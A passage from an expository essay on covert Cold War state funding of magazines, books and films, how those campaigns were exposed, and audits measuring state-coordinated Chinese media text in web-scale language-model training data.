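Some magazines outside the Congress also benefited from its money. It bought copies of *Partisan Review* in bulk, much as the British bought Background Books. *A Lost Opportunity to Learn Lessons from the Cultural Cold War* (Slick, 2017) acknowledges that *The Paris Review* earned money by selling reprints to the Congress's magazines. A writer could therefore sell a story to an independent magazine and have it reappear in a sponsored one.

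The CIA exercised control mainly through Josselson. Headquarters trusted him and generally followed his lead on how to balance attacking communism against seeming credible to people who disliked American policy. Most editors knew him only as the man who ran the Paris office. When he complained about an article, they could not tell whether the complaint was his own, the Congress's or the CIA's.

### What the editors knew

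A few people outside the CIA knew of its role. In 1952 its officers told the philosopher Sidney Hook, who led the Congress's American branch. Many others had heard rumours. T. S. Eliot declined to write for *Encounter* in October 1953, the month it first appeared, because he thought it was "obviously published under American auspices". He guessed the country correctly but did not identify an intelligence agency.

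People who heard the rumours had different reasons for not pursuing them. Kristol thought the CIA concentrated on espionage, and could not imagine Eisenhower's Secretary of State paying for a group of social democrats. Norman Podhoretz, who hoped to succeed Kristol in 1958, thought asking was pointless because anyone who knew would have to deny it. Walter Laqueur, who edited the Congress's journal *Soviet Survey*, admitted that he had not tried very hard to find out. All three statements appear in the CIA history and are recollections by people with reputations to protect, but Podhoretz was right that asking would not have helped much.

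Stephen Spender, the English poet who edited *Encounter* with Kristol and then with Lasky, demanded answers about secret donors in letters from 1963 and 1964. He received assurances, and resigned in 1967 when he learned that they were false. Harding cites the letters in *‘Our greatest asset’*, a study of the magazine based on several archives.

Lasky's position is less clear. In 1966 he joined Spender and Kristol in telling The New York Times that they knew of no indirect CIA funding. In 1967 the Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien reported in New Left Review that Lasky had since admitted that he had known about it in 1963. Thomas Braden, a former CIA official, wrote the same year that an agent had become an editor of *Encounter*, but did not name the agent. Lasky told the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that if there had been an agent, it "could only have been Kristol or Spender", according to The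 Common Reader's *Stephen Spender and the CIA*. Harding found no public evidence that the agent was Lasky.

The CIA benefited from this ignorance. According to the agency's history, unwitting Americans made effective agents because their support for the Congress seemed spontaneous and sincere. Their support usually was sincere. The novelists John Steinbeck, Ralph Ellison and John Dos Passos, for example, did not have to feign their beliefs when the Congress helped send them and others to a writers' conference in Tokyo in 1957. The Congress afterwards took credit for weakening neutralism among Japanese intellectuals.

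Harding suggests that Josselson may have kept the secret from Kristol and Spender to protect their editorial freedom. This reasoning has some merit, since editors cannot adjust a magazine to please a funder they do not know about. But the secrecy also meant that Spender could not decide whether to take the money, or warn his contributors about it. He minded the secret funding very much. Berlin said afterwards that he would not have objected to American money if *Encounter* had declared its source.

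### *Encounter*

The plan for *Encounter* came from the CIA and MI6. *How the CIA plotted against us* (Saunders, 1999) reports that senior officials from both services met in London in early 1951 to discuss an "Anglo-American left-of-centre publication". They were worried about the *New Statesman*, a left-wing weekly with a circulation of 85,000, which they considered soft on communism. The CIA was already subsidising another journal, *Twentieth Century*, on the understanding that it would rebut the *New Statesman*'s positions.

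In spring 1952 Josselson and two other intelligence officers, one of them British, had lunch at a London club and settled how to run the new magazine. They discussed its funding, its distribution, its editors, whom both services would have to clear, and how to monitor, guide and, in the last resort, control what it printed. The CIA provided most of the money. The British gave a smaller amount, some in cash in brown envelopes and some through cheques signed by the film director Alexander Korda and the millionaire Victor Rothschild, who both knew they were passing on government money.

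The magazine was good. It published Nancy Mitford's essay on upper-class English usage, Isaiah Berlin on Russian writers, Philip Larkin's "The Whitsun Weddings" and C. P. Snow's lecture on the "two cultures" of science and literature. Under Lasky its circulation passed 30,000, and about 20,000 readers stayed after the scandal. Most of these pieces had little to do with the Cold War and would be useless as evidence to anyone looking for propaganda.

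Some contributors may have served the sponsor without knowing it. O'Brien argued in a 1966 lecture that distinguished writers of complete integrity had unconsciously lent their standing to lesser writers in the same pages, whose work was steadily political. If he was right, a poem by Larkin made an article defending American policy a little more respectable.

### Who controlled the text?

The archives contain some clear cases of interference. Josselson is known to have stopped two contributions to *Encounter*. One was "America! America!", Dwight Macdonald's scathing essay on American life, which then appeared in the Congress's Italian magazine. Saunders quotes a letter in which a Congress official reproached the editors for accepting a piece that criticized American policy on China. The official reminded them that they had agreed to show the Paris office all articles on controversial topics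 before anyone else outside the magazine saw them.

Other documents show that editors often resisted. In 1955 Josselson complained to Kristol that *Encounter* was "the weakest link in the chain" of Congress publications. Harding reports that the minutes of the Congress's executive committee show no systematic manipulation of the magazine.

Editorial control varied across the other journals. *Campaigning Culture and the Global Cold War*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of a book with studies of 15 of the journals, reports that Josselson constantly meddled in the Spanish-language magazine *Cuadernos* without improving it. The editor of *Science and Freedom*, which lasted seven years, mostly ignored advice from Paris and even printed an article that compared the position of academics under Mao favourably with that of academics in the West.

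O'Brien thought that counting interventions missed the point, because a sponsor who has hand-picked the right editor never needs to put pressure on him. In 1963, before he knew about the CIA's money, he had reviewed an anthology from *Encounter* and gone back through its files. He found great vigilance about oppression in communist countries, and almost none about Cuba under the dictator Batista, Nicaragua, Guatemala, South Vietnam or South Korea. The magazine had also played down the oppression of black Americans until the news made that impossible. When the CIA's funding was revealed, *Encounter*'s defenders said that the magazine had formed its policy independently. O'Brien replied that this could be true without affecting his argument.

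O'Brien's 1963 review is the best evidence that careful reading can reveal something about a sponsored magazine. But he had to read years of issues, because the bias he described lay in what the magazine left out. A single article on Hungary would not have shown him that articles on Guatemala were missing. The political slant he found also did not tell him who was paying. Frank Kermode, another editor, said that Lasky's politics resembled the State Department's because Lasky believed the State Department was mostly right.

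Other readers dispute that *Encounter* was slanted. Harding points out that in 1957 it published Mary McCarthy's sympathetic account of the playwright Arthur Miller's refusal to name names to a congressional committee, and that *Encounter* defended Miller's civil liberties more strongly than *Partisan Review* or *Commentary* did. Saunders thinks that the magazine generally avoided the subject of McCarthyism and was mild when it did not. To settle this, someone would have to compare *Encounter*'s coverage, subject by subject, with that of similar magazines that had no secret sponsor.

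Warner's history gives more weight to the magazines' independence. Josselson insisted that left-wing readers would trust the Congress only if it sometimes criticised the United States. In April 1953 the Congress asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom an American court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Later it sent messages against segregation to the governor of Alabama. In Josselson's view such statements did no harm and improved the Congress's reputation with its "target" audience. He probably also believed them, since he was on the left.

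Loyalty to the sponsor is therefore an unreliable way to identify sponsored writing. A reader in 1953 might reasonably have taken the Rosenberg appeal as proof that the American government was not behind the Congress. Developers could easily build the same mistake into software by having it flag only text that always takes one government's side.

Laqueur went further than Warner. He thought the Congress's seminars and publications would quite likely have had less freedom under the big private foundations than under the CIA. A later case supports him. The Ford Foundation paid for most of the Latin American magazine *Mundo Nuevo* and, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books, interfered far more directly than the CIA ever had. But Richard Krygier, who ran the Congress's Australian branch, wrote in 1969 that he had much more freedom now that Ford had taken over the whole organisation, because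 Josselson and his colleagues had worried that the Australians were too right-wing. Laqueur may have disagreed with Josselson less often than Krygier did.

Slick, a former CIA officer, also rejects the charge that the agency regularly censored its magazines. The book he was reviewing, Joel Whitney's *Finks*, bases this charge on one declassified memo about the content of a funded journal. Slick thinks the official who wrote the memo was making a minimal effort to check that taxpayers were getting what they paid for. That is a fair objection to "regularly", but it also implies that officials looked at the content and had a view on what it should achieve.

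Saunders draws a harsher conclusion from much the same record. She accepts that the CIA did not require its magazines to support every American policy, and that *Encounter* published left-wing views. She objects that the magazine limited the range of opinion on American foreign policy. The philosopher Richard Wollheim told her that it appeared to publish the whole spectrum of opinion while always cutting it off at a certain point. If so, the evidence of sponsorship lies largely in articles that never appeared. Historians can trace some of these through surviving rejection letters, but not those that writers decided not to propose.

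Hugh Wilford, a historian of the CIA's front organisations, puts more emphasis on the people who took the money. In his account, editors and authors stubbornly pursued their own interests, and the CIA did not always get what it had paid for. *Science and Freedom* is an example. Even a perfect list of sponsored magazines would therefore include plenty of writing that was useless or unwelcome to the sponsor. Deleting everything on the list from a training set would remove some of Chinua Achebe's work along with the propaganda, because it appeared in *Transition*, a Ugandan magazine that the Congress supported.

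These accounts differ mostly in emphasis and moral judgement. In all of them, the CIA influenced the magazines more by choosing whom to fund than by telling writers what to write. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who knew of the subsidies while working in the Kennedy White House, later defended them by saying that they had helped groups "do better what they were doing anyway", according to Persuasion's *The Long War of Ideas*.

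A little probability shows how much reading can reveal. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is sponsored, after someone has read it, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(text | sponsored) / P(text | not sponsored).

If a sincere author would have written the same article for an unsponsored magazine, the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and reading the article provides no information about the sponsor. A long run of issues can be more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that one magazine in 20 has a secret sponsor and that the silences O'Brien noticed are four times as common in those magazines as in others. For a magazine with those silences, the odds of a secret sponsor rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. That would justify looking into the magazine's finances but would be a poor basis for an accusation.

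### *The China Quarterly*

*Encounter* closed around 1990 and now interests mainly historians. *The China Quarterly*, which the Congress for Cultural Freedom founded in 1960, is still a leading academic journal on China, and scholars still cite its early articles.

*The China Quarterly*, first edited by Roderick MacFarquhar, grew out of *Soviet Survey*. MacFarquhar recalled in *The Founding of The China Quarterly* (1995) that the editors of *Soviet Survey* persuaded the Paris headquarters that China deserved its own journal. Laqueur offered him the editorship in early 1959, when MacFarquhar was 28 and covered China for The Daily Telegraph.

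The Congress published the journal, and the CIA was the Congress's main source of money until 1966, so the CIA indirectly paid for at least part of the journal's early work. The share is uncertain because the journal also had subscribers. MacFarquhar said that he had not known about the CIA's role in the Congress and that the Congress did not influence his editing.

However, he knowingly printed articles that the CIA and Britain's Information Research Department supplied, and he gave their writers pseudonyms. Nothing similar is known about *Encounter*'s poets. Readers saw the name of a scholar who did not exist and could not learn that the real author worked for a government. The articles may have been accurate, and even unusually well informed, because intelligence agencies had material on China that universities lacked. But a scholar who cites one today may unknowingly present a government's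 analysis as independent research.

MacFarquhar had few authors to choose from. When he toured American universities in 1959, he found that even those with large China programmes employed mostly historians, who were not studying the People's Republic. *In Memoriam Roderick Lemonde MacFarquhar, 1930–2019* (Fewsmith, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) recounts that he turned to several former and serving government officials for the first issue. A former American diplomat in Beijing wrote the lead article. With so few authors in the field, even a handful of articles from two governments could have made up a large share of the writing on the topic, as could the CIA's books on China.

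Library records preserve only part of this history. CCA's catalogue entry for *The China quarterly* names the Congress for Cultural Freedom in Paris as the original publisher and lists the later changes of publisher. This is useful to readers who already know who funded the Congress, but the entry has no field for the publisher's source of funding. An entry for the journal also could not show which contributors used false names.

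### The ending of *Animal Farm*

Readers can sometimes see what a sponsor wanted by comparing a sponsored adaptation with the original. In George Orwell's *Animal Farm* (1945), farm animals drive out their human owner and then fall under the rule of the pigs, as Russia fell under Stalin's rule after its revolution. In the last scene, the pigs are dining with human farmers, and the other animals looking on can no longer tell pigs from humans.

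The 1954 animated film of *Animal Farm* leaves the human farmers out of the final gathering, and the animals, led by Benjamin the donkey, storm the farmhouse and overthrow the pigs. Orwell's ending condemned the Soviet leaders by showing that they had become as bad as the capitalists they dealt with. Without the farmers, that comparison largely disappears, and the new ending suggests that people under communist rule should rise up.

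The CIA paid for the film through Louis de Rochemont, an American producer known for the *March of Time* newsreels. He hired Halas and Batchelor, a London animation studio run by John Halas and his wife, Joy Batchelor. They had a contract with a real producer, and no one has shown that they knew where his money came from. E. Howard Hunt, the CIA officer who had dealt with Praeger, described the agency's role in the film in his 1974 memoir. Hunt also wrote spy novels, and some of the colourful details in his account are doubtful, but later research confirmed the funding.

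How far the CIA dictated the ending is harder to establish. The most detailed study, *Orwell Subverted* (2007) by the historian Daniel Leab, draws on the filmmakers' papers. Leab found that de Rochemont's unnamed "investors" commented on the scripts and pressed for political changes. For instance, they worried that Snowball, the pig who stands for Trotsky, was too attractive, and they wanted a more hopeful ending. Since the investors were a cover for the CIA, the agency clearly influenced the change.

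This doesn't show that the CIA wrote the ending and forced it on the studio. The script went through many versions. The couple's daughter, Vivien Halas, has said that there were heated arguments about the ending and that her mother thought it was wrong to change it. John Halas defended the new ending in public, saying that audiences needed some hope. He may have believed this from the start or come to believe it later. Film companies often replace bleak endings for commercial reasons, and de Rochemont had to sell tickets.

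So the sponsor did change the film, and anyone who had read the novel could see the difference. But a viewer in 1954 would have had no reason to connect the happy ending with an intelligence agency. A researcher can see exactly what changed by comparing the film with the book, but needs the producer's papers to find out who wanted the change. Most sponsored articles have no earlier version to compare them with.

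### A West German magazine with East German money

Communist organisations had used similar methods before the CIA existed. In the 1920s the German communist Willi Münzenberg developed ways to direct sympathetic Westerners through organisations that appeared independent. The CIA history lists American associations of writers and artists among the communist fronts of the 1930s.

In a well-documented later case, the West German magazine *konkret* received secret money from East Germany until 1964. The money came through the West German Communist Party, which West Germany's constitutional court had banned in 1956 and whose leaders worked from East Berlin. Klaus Rainer Röhl founded the magazine in Hamburg in 1955 as a student paper under another title, and it became one of the best-known magazines of the West German left. Its chief editor in the early 1960s was Ulrike Meinhof, who later helped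 found the terrorist group Red Army Faction.

Röhl disclosed the payments himself in a 1974 memoir. His daughter with Meinhof, the journalist Bettina Röhl, later published a book on the magazine that drew on East German and party records. His admission is strong evidence because it damaged his own claim to independence, and the records support it. The details are less certain, because Röhl had quarrelled with the party by the time he wrote and his daughter is a severe critic of her parents' politics. Historians also have nothing on *konkret* comparable to Warner's history, in which an employee of the sponsor describes the whole operation.

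Both Röhl and Meinhof had secretly joined the banned party, so East Berlin, like the CIA, was paying people who already held many of the views it wanted to hear. But they were less obedient than it hoped. The party and the magazine fell out in 1964, and *konkret* kept publishing after the payments stopped.

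## How the campaigns were exposed, and how long it took

Röhl revealed *konkret*'s funding himself, ten years after the payments stopped. The CIA's funding of magazines and student groups was exposed while the agency was still paying many of them, largely because American charities had to file tax returns that the public could read.

### The tax returns

Officials in Washington saw the risk of exposure years before any journalist did. In February 1961 Dean Rusk, the new Secretary of State, suggested to Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that the government might pay for some of the agency's secret projects openly. According to Warner's CIA history, Dulles never answered substantively. Another official feared a "cultural U-2 incident", a reference to the American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960. In 1962 the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, also warned of exposure.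 Friendly tax officials had said that computerised records and closer audits would eventually reveal the payments. The staff who ran the conduits thought Houston was exaggerating.

Wright Patman, a congressman from Texas, was investigating tax-exempt foundations because he distrusted their investments. One of them was the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a real foundation that had passed on CIA money, and the tax service told him in confidence about the connection. He also learned that the CIA had kept using the fund for two years after hearing that it was under investigation for tax fraud. On 10 August 1964 he asked the agency for a briefing. It sent someone who answered all but one of his questions and promised to return with more information, which never arrived. On 31 August, in an open hearing, Patman named the Kaplan Fund as a CIA conduit and listed eight other bodies that had given it money. CIA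 staff came to call them the "Patman Eight".

Patman then dropped the subject because the CIA's acting director and senior tax officials had persuaded him to say no more. *How Patman Expose Died* (Burke, 1967) describes a closed meeting between the committee and officials, after which the hearings turned to other subjects and government sources stopped talking. The New York Times printed an editorial against such funding on 4 September, but for more than a year the press did little with the eight names.

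The names mattered because of the 990-A, a form that foundations filed every year. Burke explains that the public part of the form covered the grants a foundation paid out but not the money it received. Some of the foundations that helped the CIA filled it in wrongly and listed their donors in the public part. Anyone who read the files could therefore see that a foundation had received a sum from one of the Patman Eight and paid the same sum to a student group or a magazine. The CIA stopped using the eight, and the tax service restricted access to their files. New conduits could not have solved the problem, because the old grants still linked the recipients to the names that Patman had read out.

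### Two stories in the spring of 1966

The New York Times assigned several reporters to investigate the rumours in late 1965. On 27 April 1966 it reported that the CIA had supported the Congress for Cultural Freedom and that *Encounter* had long benefited indirectly.

The denials came from prominent people. O'Brien recalls in *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free* that Arthur Schlesinger, who knew about the subsidies, and three others wrote to the New York Times praising the Congress's independence in terms that made the story sound improbable. In *Freedom of Encounter Magazine*, Lasky and Kristol (1966) pointed out that directories listed the Congress's donors, with their officers' names and a description of their activities. This was a reasonable argument, though real foundations could also be conduits for secret funding. The Times stood by its statement but said it had not meant to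 question anyone's independence.

The passage O'Brien quotes from the newspaper cites no document, so readers had to decide whether to believe a reporter or several famous writers. The story still caused trouble for the Congress's affiliates in India and the Middle East, and damaged the Congress enough that the CIA cut its ties with it that September. O'Brien repeated the report in a lecture in May. In July, delegates to an international writers' congress received printed extracts, which brought the news to countries where few people saw The New York Times.

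The other story, in The Nation on 9 May, had better evidence but a less famous target. Its author, Robert Sherrill, relied on Group Research, a Washington organisation sponsored by leaders of the car workers' union to investigate right-wing foundations. Group Research had gone through the tax records of the Patman Eight and concluded that the CIA had sent $100,000 through them to the American Friends of the Middle East, a group that promoted good relations with Arab countries. Like Patman, Group Research's staff had come across the CIA's money while looking for something else.

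In October 1966 an internal CIA study assessed the risk that the agency's secret grants would be exposed. The grants were unusually large, and most fell under "international activities", a small category in which they were easy to spot. Anyone who found one grant could use it to find others. The study found "far more on the public record" than the agency had realised. Its author guessed that with luck the agency might have two or three years before someone put the pieces together, but it ended up having only four months.

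### *Ramparts* and the student association

Michael Wood, a former employee of the National Student Association, told the left-wing San Francisco magazine *Ramparts* that the CIA was paying for the association's international work. The arrangement dated from 1952. The U.S. Senate's inquiry later established that the CIA briefed two of the association's officers each year, the president and the vice-president for international affairs, and had them sign a promise of secrecy. Because the association elected new leaders every year, the number of former leaders who had to keep the secret kept growing. At two a year, about thirty students would have known it by 1967.

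The association could easily have dismissed one former employee as a liar. The magazine's reporters therefore compared his account with the foundations' records, although nobody at the foundations would speak to them. The CIA history sets out the links they found:

- Four of the Patman Eight had given money to two Boston foundations, Independence and J. Frederick Brown, which shared an address.
- Both Boston foundations had made grants to the student association and to the American Friends of the Middle East, which The Nation had already connected with the CIA.
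- In 1964 the Sidney and Esther Rabb Foundation gave the student association $6,000 to clear a debt. In the same year it received $6,000 from the Price Fund, one of the Patman Eight.
- The Rabb Foundation received $15,000 from the Independence Foundation, and soon afterwards gave $15,000 to the Farfield Foundation, the patron of the Congress for Cultural Freedom.

Several matching payments, all leading back to names on Patman's list, are much harder to explain as coincidence than two charities sharing an office or a single match of a round sum like $6,000. Wood's account identified who was behind the Price Fund, which the records could not show. On 14 February 1967 the association's leaders admitted the funding and the State Department confirmed it. Langbart, an archivist at the U.S. National Archives, notes that the first newspaper reports appeared while *Ramparts* was still advertising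 the issue that contained its story.

Reporters now had one certain case and could use it to find others. In less than a week they identified dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations that the CIA had secretly funded, according to the CIA history. By 25 February Burke could give amounts for many of them. The Independence Foundation, for example, had paid the student association $256,483 between 1960 and 1965, and a Houston foundation had received $655,000 from seven of the CIA's fronts. But foundations had mixed the CIA's money with their own, so Burke could not always tell which grants the CIA had funded.

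### Britain's department and its successor

Parliament funded the Information Research Department through the "secret vote", the sum it sets aside for intelligence work without seeing the details. There were no tax returns to find, so journalists needed leaks to expose the department.

The Guardian published first, on Friday 27 January 1978. Cobain recounts that The Observer had worked on the story for months and planned to run it that Sunday. Fletcher and colleagues at The Observer had Foreign Office documents from the 1940s, the accounts of the front company Ampersand, and confirmation from an Ampersand director of where its money came from. This was stronger evidence than The New York Times had offered about *Encounter*, and nobody of Schlesinger's standing came forward to deny it.

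Both newspapers had links to the department. Its list of approved journalists included four at The Guardian and two at The Observer. Being on the list meant only that the department offered a journalist material, which they did not always accept. Hella Pick, who reported for The Guardian on how the Soviet press covered the story, was on the list. The Observer's foreign news service had also agreed to let the department distribute its articles abroad cheaply or free, provided nobody altered them. Dozens of British journalists must have known that the department existed and sent out briefings, though far fewer would have known about the books.

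Moscow had known about the department almost from the start, because in 1948 it briefly employed Guy Burgess, a Foreign Office official who was spying for the Soviet Union. For thirty years, British readers therefore knew less about the department than the Soviet government it was meant to work against.

Ministers admitted very little. Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, shows that on 1 February the Labour MP Neil Kinnock asked what the department's terms of reference had been regarding British journalists. The minister, Evan Luard, gave an accurate but incomplete answer. He said the department had compiled reports for embassies and that copies also went to "a number of interested people" in Britain.

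The press also reported that the department had closed in May 1977, but its most secret section had stayed open under the same management as the Special Producer Unit. In December 1978 the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, warned the Prime Minister that the unit was large enough to attract investigative journalists, but none of them found it. In 1984 the unit produced 626 items for the world's press.

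That year a Soviet journalist came close to exposing the unit. Oleg Bitov, who had spent months writing anti-Soviet articles in London, reappeared in Moscow and told a press conference that British agents had drugged and kidnapped him. He named Peter Joy, a former head of the unit, as the man responsible for his "literary activity". Cobain thinks this detail rings true. The kidnapping claim was probably false, since MI5 told Margaret Thatcher that Bitov had asked for asylum, and the Foreign Office called his allegations "absurd and offensive". Few people in Britain had reason to separate the detail about Joy from the rest of the story.

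In 1997 Owen told an interviewer that a covert unit had survived the closure, and hardly anyone noticed. A secret review that described the plan reached the National Archives in 2008, where it was one of more than 15 million files. A reader would have had to know the name "Special Producer Unit" to look for it. The Foreign Office still withholds a 1985 file on the unit's future and refused a request for it in 2025.

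### How long exposure took

Rumours of secret American funding surrounded the Congress for Cultural Freedom from its first conference in 1950, so the date of the first rumour is a poor measure of how well a secret was kept. The table dates exposure from the first public account that came from an insider, a news organisation or an official inquiry and was supported by later evidence.

| Campaign | Start | First credible exposure | Years between | What gave it away |
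|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington House | September 1914 | 1918 | about 4 | Insider's magazine article |
| CIA funding of the National Student Association | 1952 | February 1967 | 15 | Insider, then money trail |
| Congress for Cultural Freedom and its magazines | June 1950 | April 1966 | 16 | Press inquiry prompted partly by Patman's money trail |
| *konkret* | 1955 or later | 1974 | up to 19 | Insider's memoir |
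| Special Producer Unit | May 1977 | 1997 | 20 | Insider's interview, then archive |
| CIA book publishing | 1951 or earlier | 1976 | at least 25 | Senate inquiry with access to some files |
| Information Research Department | January 1948 | January 1978 | 30 | Leaked documents, company accounts and insider |
| CIA book mailings to communist Europe | July 1956 | after September 1991 | more than 35 | Former staff and surviving papers |

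Some of these dates involve a judgement. The press had linked one publisher, Praeger, to the CIA before 1976, but the Senate's report was the first to show that the agency had backed more than a thousand books. The 1951 start comes from the earliest titles that Crewdson's sources named. Patman's hearing led reporters to both the Congress and the student association, so they are not independent cases.

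Half of the eight campaigns lasted 20 years or more before anyone exposed them. Insiders contributed to most of the exposures. Tracing money exposed campaigns only in the United States, where the law made charities report their grants to an office that let the public see the returns. The returns had been available for years, but they were of little use until Patman supplied eight names to start from, and they proved nothing about the CIA until Wood and the State Department confirmed one case.

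Reporters exposed the Free Europe Committee's CIA funding in 1967, but they did not look closely at everything the committee did with the money, and its book-mailing programme went on under other names for another 24 years.

The table almost certainly makes exposure look faster than it really was, because it can include only campaigns that somebody found. Let T be the number of years from a campaign's start to its exposure, and c the number of years in which anyone has had a chance to expose it. A campaign enters the table only if T ≤ c, and

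E[T | T ≤ c] ≤ E[T].

The average delay among the campaigns found so far cannot be longer than the average among all campaigns, including those still secret. Anyone making this table in 1990 would have recorded that Britain's covert press work ended in 1977. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, since most of the rows are American or British, which may reflect how much those states have disclosed more than how much they did.

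### Did anyone find a sponsor by reading the texts?

Nobody exposed any of these eight campaigns from the texts alone. O'Brien came closest with his 1963 review of *Encounter*, but the review became evidence about a sponsor only after others had discovered the funding.

A careful reader could get further with a single book. Soon after *The Penkovskiy Papers* appeared in 1965, Victor Zorza, who wrote about communist countries for The Guardian, argued from its language and contents that Penkovsky could not have written it and that the CIA probably had. He was broadly right, but other readers had only his judgement to rely on until the Senate's inquiry confirmed the CIA's role in 1976.

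Zorza could test the publisher's claim that a Soviet colonel had written the text because he knew how Soviet officials wrote. Most sponsored writing can't be tested this way. A sincere essay in *Encounter*, for example, was written by the person named as its author. Text analysis may therefore be a reasonable way to detect forged authorship but a poor way to detect hidden payment.

### Sponsors without titles

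The exposures named far more sponsors and conduits than individual works. This matters less for a magazine. Once readers know who paid for *Encounter*, they can look up every issue from those years, whereas each book has to be disclosed separately.

The Church Committee did not provide a list of the books. Its report discusses only a few of the thousand or more published before the end of 1967, and the CIA withheld some titles and authors of later books from the committee. In November 1976, Lewis Lapham, the editor of *Harper's* magazine, and the journalist Victor Navasky, who wanted the list for an article, signed a letter asking the CIA's director for the titles, authors and publishers of the thousand books (Lapham, 1976, *Letter to Mr. George Bush from Lewis H. Lapham*). They wrote that they expected a reply within ten working days.

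The agency refused, and Navasky sued in 1977. He mainly wanted to know about American books whose authors did not know of the CIA's part in them. According to the U.S. District Court's *Navasky v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), the CIA identified 85 documents covered by the main parts of his request and released copies of 61, with all substantive content deleted.

The court rejected the CIA's first argument, that a list would reveal its intelligence sources and methods. The agency then won by arguing that the list would harm foreign relations. Metzner (1981) ruled in *Navasky v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* without inspecting the documents. He accepted that countries would "certainly be upset" to learn that the CIA had aimed books at them, and that any distribution in the United States had been incidental or meant for foreign communities there. The finding about distribution is hard to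 reconcile with the CIA's own records of the China books that went mainly to American readers first.

Asking about a single book could also mean going to court. U.S. Representative Don Edwards sued for the CIA's records on Robert Moss's *Chile's Marxist Experiment*, published in Britain in 1973. Penn (1981) dealt with his case, *Edwards v. Central Intelligence Agency*, about three months before the ruling against Navasky. The lawsuit alone does not show that the CIA was involved with the book.

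Journalists have identified some of the books. Crewdson's sources said the CIA had made editorial contributions to *The Yenan Way* by Eudocio Ravines and to a memoir by Valentín González, a famous commander in the Spanish Civil War. Large New York publishers released both in 1951 and said they had not known of the CIA's involvement. But Crewdson's article names only three of Praeger's 20 to 25 volumes, along with *The New Class*. A library or AI developer trying to label every book the CIA had paid for would probably miss most of them.

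### What changed afterwards

President Johnson responded to the *Ramparts* story by appointing a three-member committee led by Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official in the State Department. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, was also a member. Katzenbach later testified that Johnson had wanted, among other things, to head off a full investigation by Congress.

After 43 days, the committee recommended that no federal agency give "any covert financial assistance or support, direct or indirect" to the country's educational or private voluntary organisations. Johnson accepted this on 29 March 1967. The policy had a real effect on American student groups and cultural associations. The CIA reviewed 77 projects and gave up many of them, and the Senate's investigators later found no breach of the policy.

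The policy did not cover foreign organisations, American businesses or individual writers. In May 1967 Desmond FitzGerald, the head of clandestine operations, told his officers that covert relations with American companies were "not, repeat, not barred", although he banned the CIA from publishing in the United States. The agency also paid some organisations in advance, before a year-end deadline, which kept them going for up to two more years. It decided to keep funding a foreign news feature service and a foreign research and publishing institute. In 1976 it was still using several hundred American academics, some of whom occasionally wrote books and other propaganda for use abroad.

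The Senate's investigators thought many of the new restrictions were meant to prevent further leaks. Johnson's decision never became a law or even a formal executive order. It also did not require anyone to tell readers which existing books and articles the CIA had paid for, so the copies already in libraries stayed as they were.

Katzenbach's committee also proposed that the government find a way to openly support worthwhile groups abroad. Johnson gave the idea to a panel under Dean Rusk, which argued over the details and reported in May 1968, when attention was on the presidential election. According to the CIA history, the panel had trouble deciding which political views deserved public money. Officials had avoided that argument when the funding was secret, because outsiders could not object to their choices.

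Congress did not set up an open alternative until 1983, when it and the Reagan administration created the National Endowment for Democracy. Readers don't need a leak or a lawsuit to find out who supports one of the endowment's grantees. But a grantee's article may not mention the grant, and then someone who finds a copy elsewhere would have to know to check.

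## Audits of training data: how much state-directed text is already there

An audit of training data, like a search for the CIA's books, needs a list of what to look for. Researchers have searched for news articles that the Chinese government scripted, websites of state media in 136 countries, and pages from the Pravda network. None of these audits could find a sincere article that a state had secretly paid for, because it would not be on any list.

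### Scripted news on Chinese web pages

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends newspapers articles to publish, and readers of a commercial newspaper may take these scripted articles for the paper's own reporting. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to earlier research by several of them, resulted from such central directives. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas with material from official sources. Its users know roughly who chose the contents. The researchers call both collections state-coordinated media.

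In spring 2024 they searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training collection drawn from Common Crawl, which contains about 189 million Chinese pages. Looking for exact copies would have missed a great deal, because a web page also contains menus, advertisements and often other articles. The team compared sequences of five consecutive words instead. For a state article A and a web page B, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the number of times that sequence i occurs in each. Their cosine similarity is

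Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²).

The score is 0 if the two texts share no sequences and 1 if they are identical. When no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the score is the number of shared sequences divided by the square root of the product of the two texts' sequence counts. For example, an article with 400 sequences and a page with 900 that share 120 would score 120/600, or 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted any page that scored at least 0.2 as a match.

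They chose this threshold after two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied the other, or both had copied a third. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of cases and the other in 94.8%. So roughly 5% to 14% of the matches near the threshold may be coincidences, and the proportion is lower for higher scores.

More than 3.1 million of the Chinese pages (1.64%) matched. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched more often, at rates from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. The keywords included Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the foreign ministry and the plenary sessions of the party's Central Committee.

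The matching pages outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio reflects the scarcity of Wikipedia pages as much as the amount of propaganda, because only 0.04% of the Chinese pages came from Wikipedia's site. A fairer comparison includes copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. When the researchers searched for text from Wikipedia articles in the same way, using a collection of similar size, they still found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated media.

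Only 12% of the matching pages were on a known government or news domain, so deleting every page from those domains would leave about 2.7 million matching pages in the corpus. Chinese government and court domains supplied 1.65% of the Chinese pages, and this group can overlap only slightly with the matching pages. Together the two groups make up a little over 3% of the Chinese pages, though much of what courts and city governments publish online is routine and has no propaganda value.

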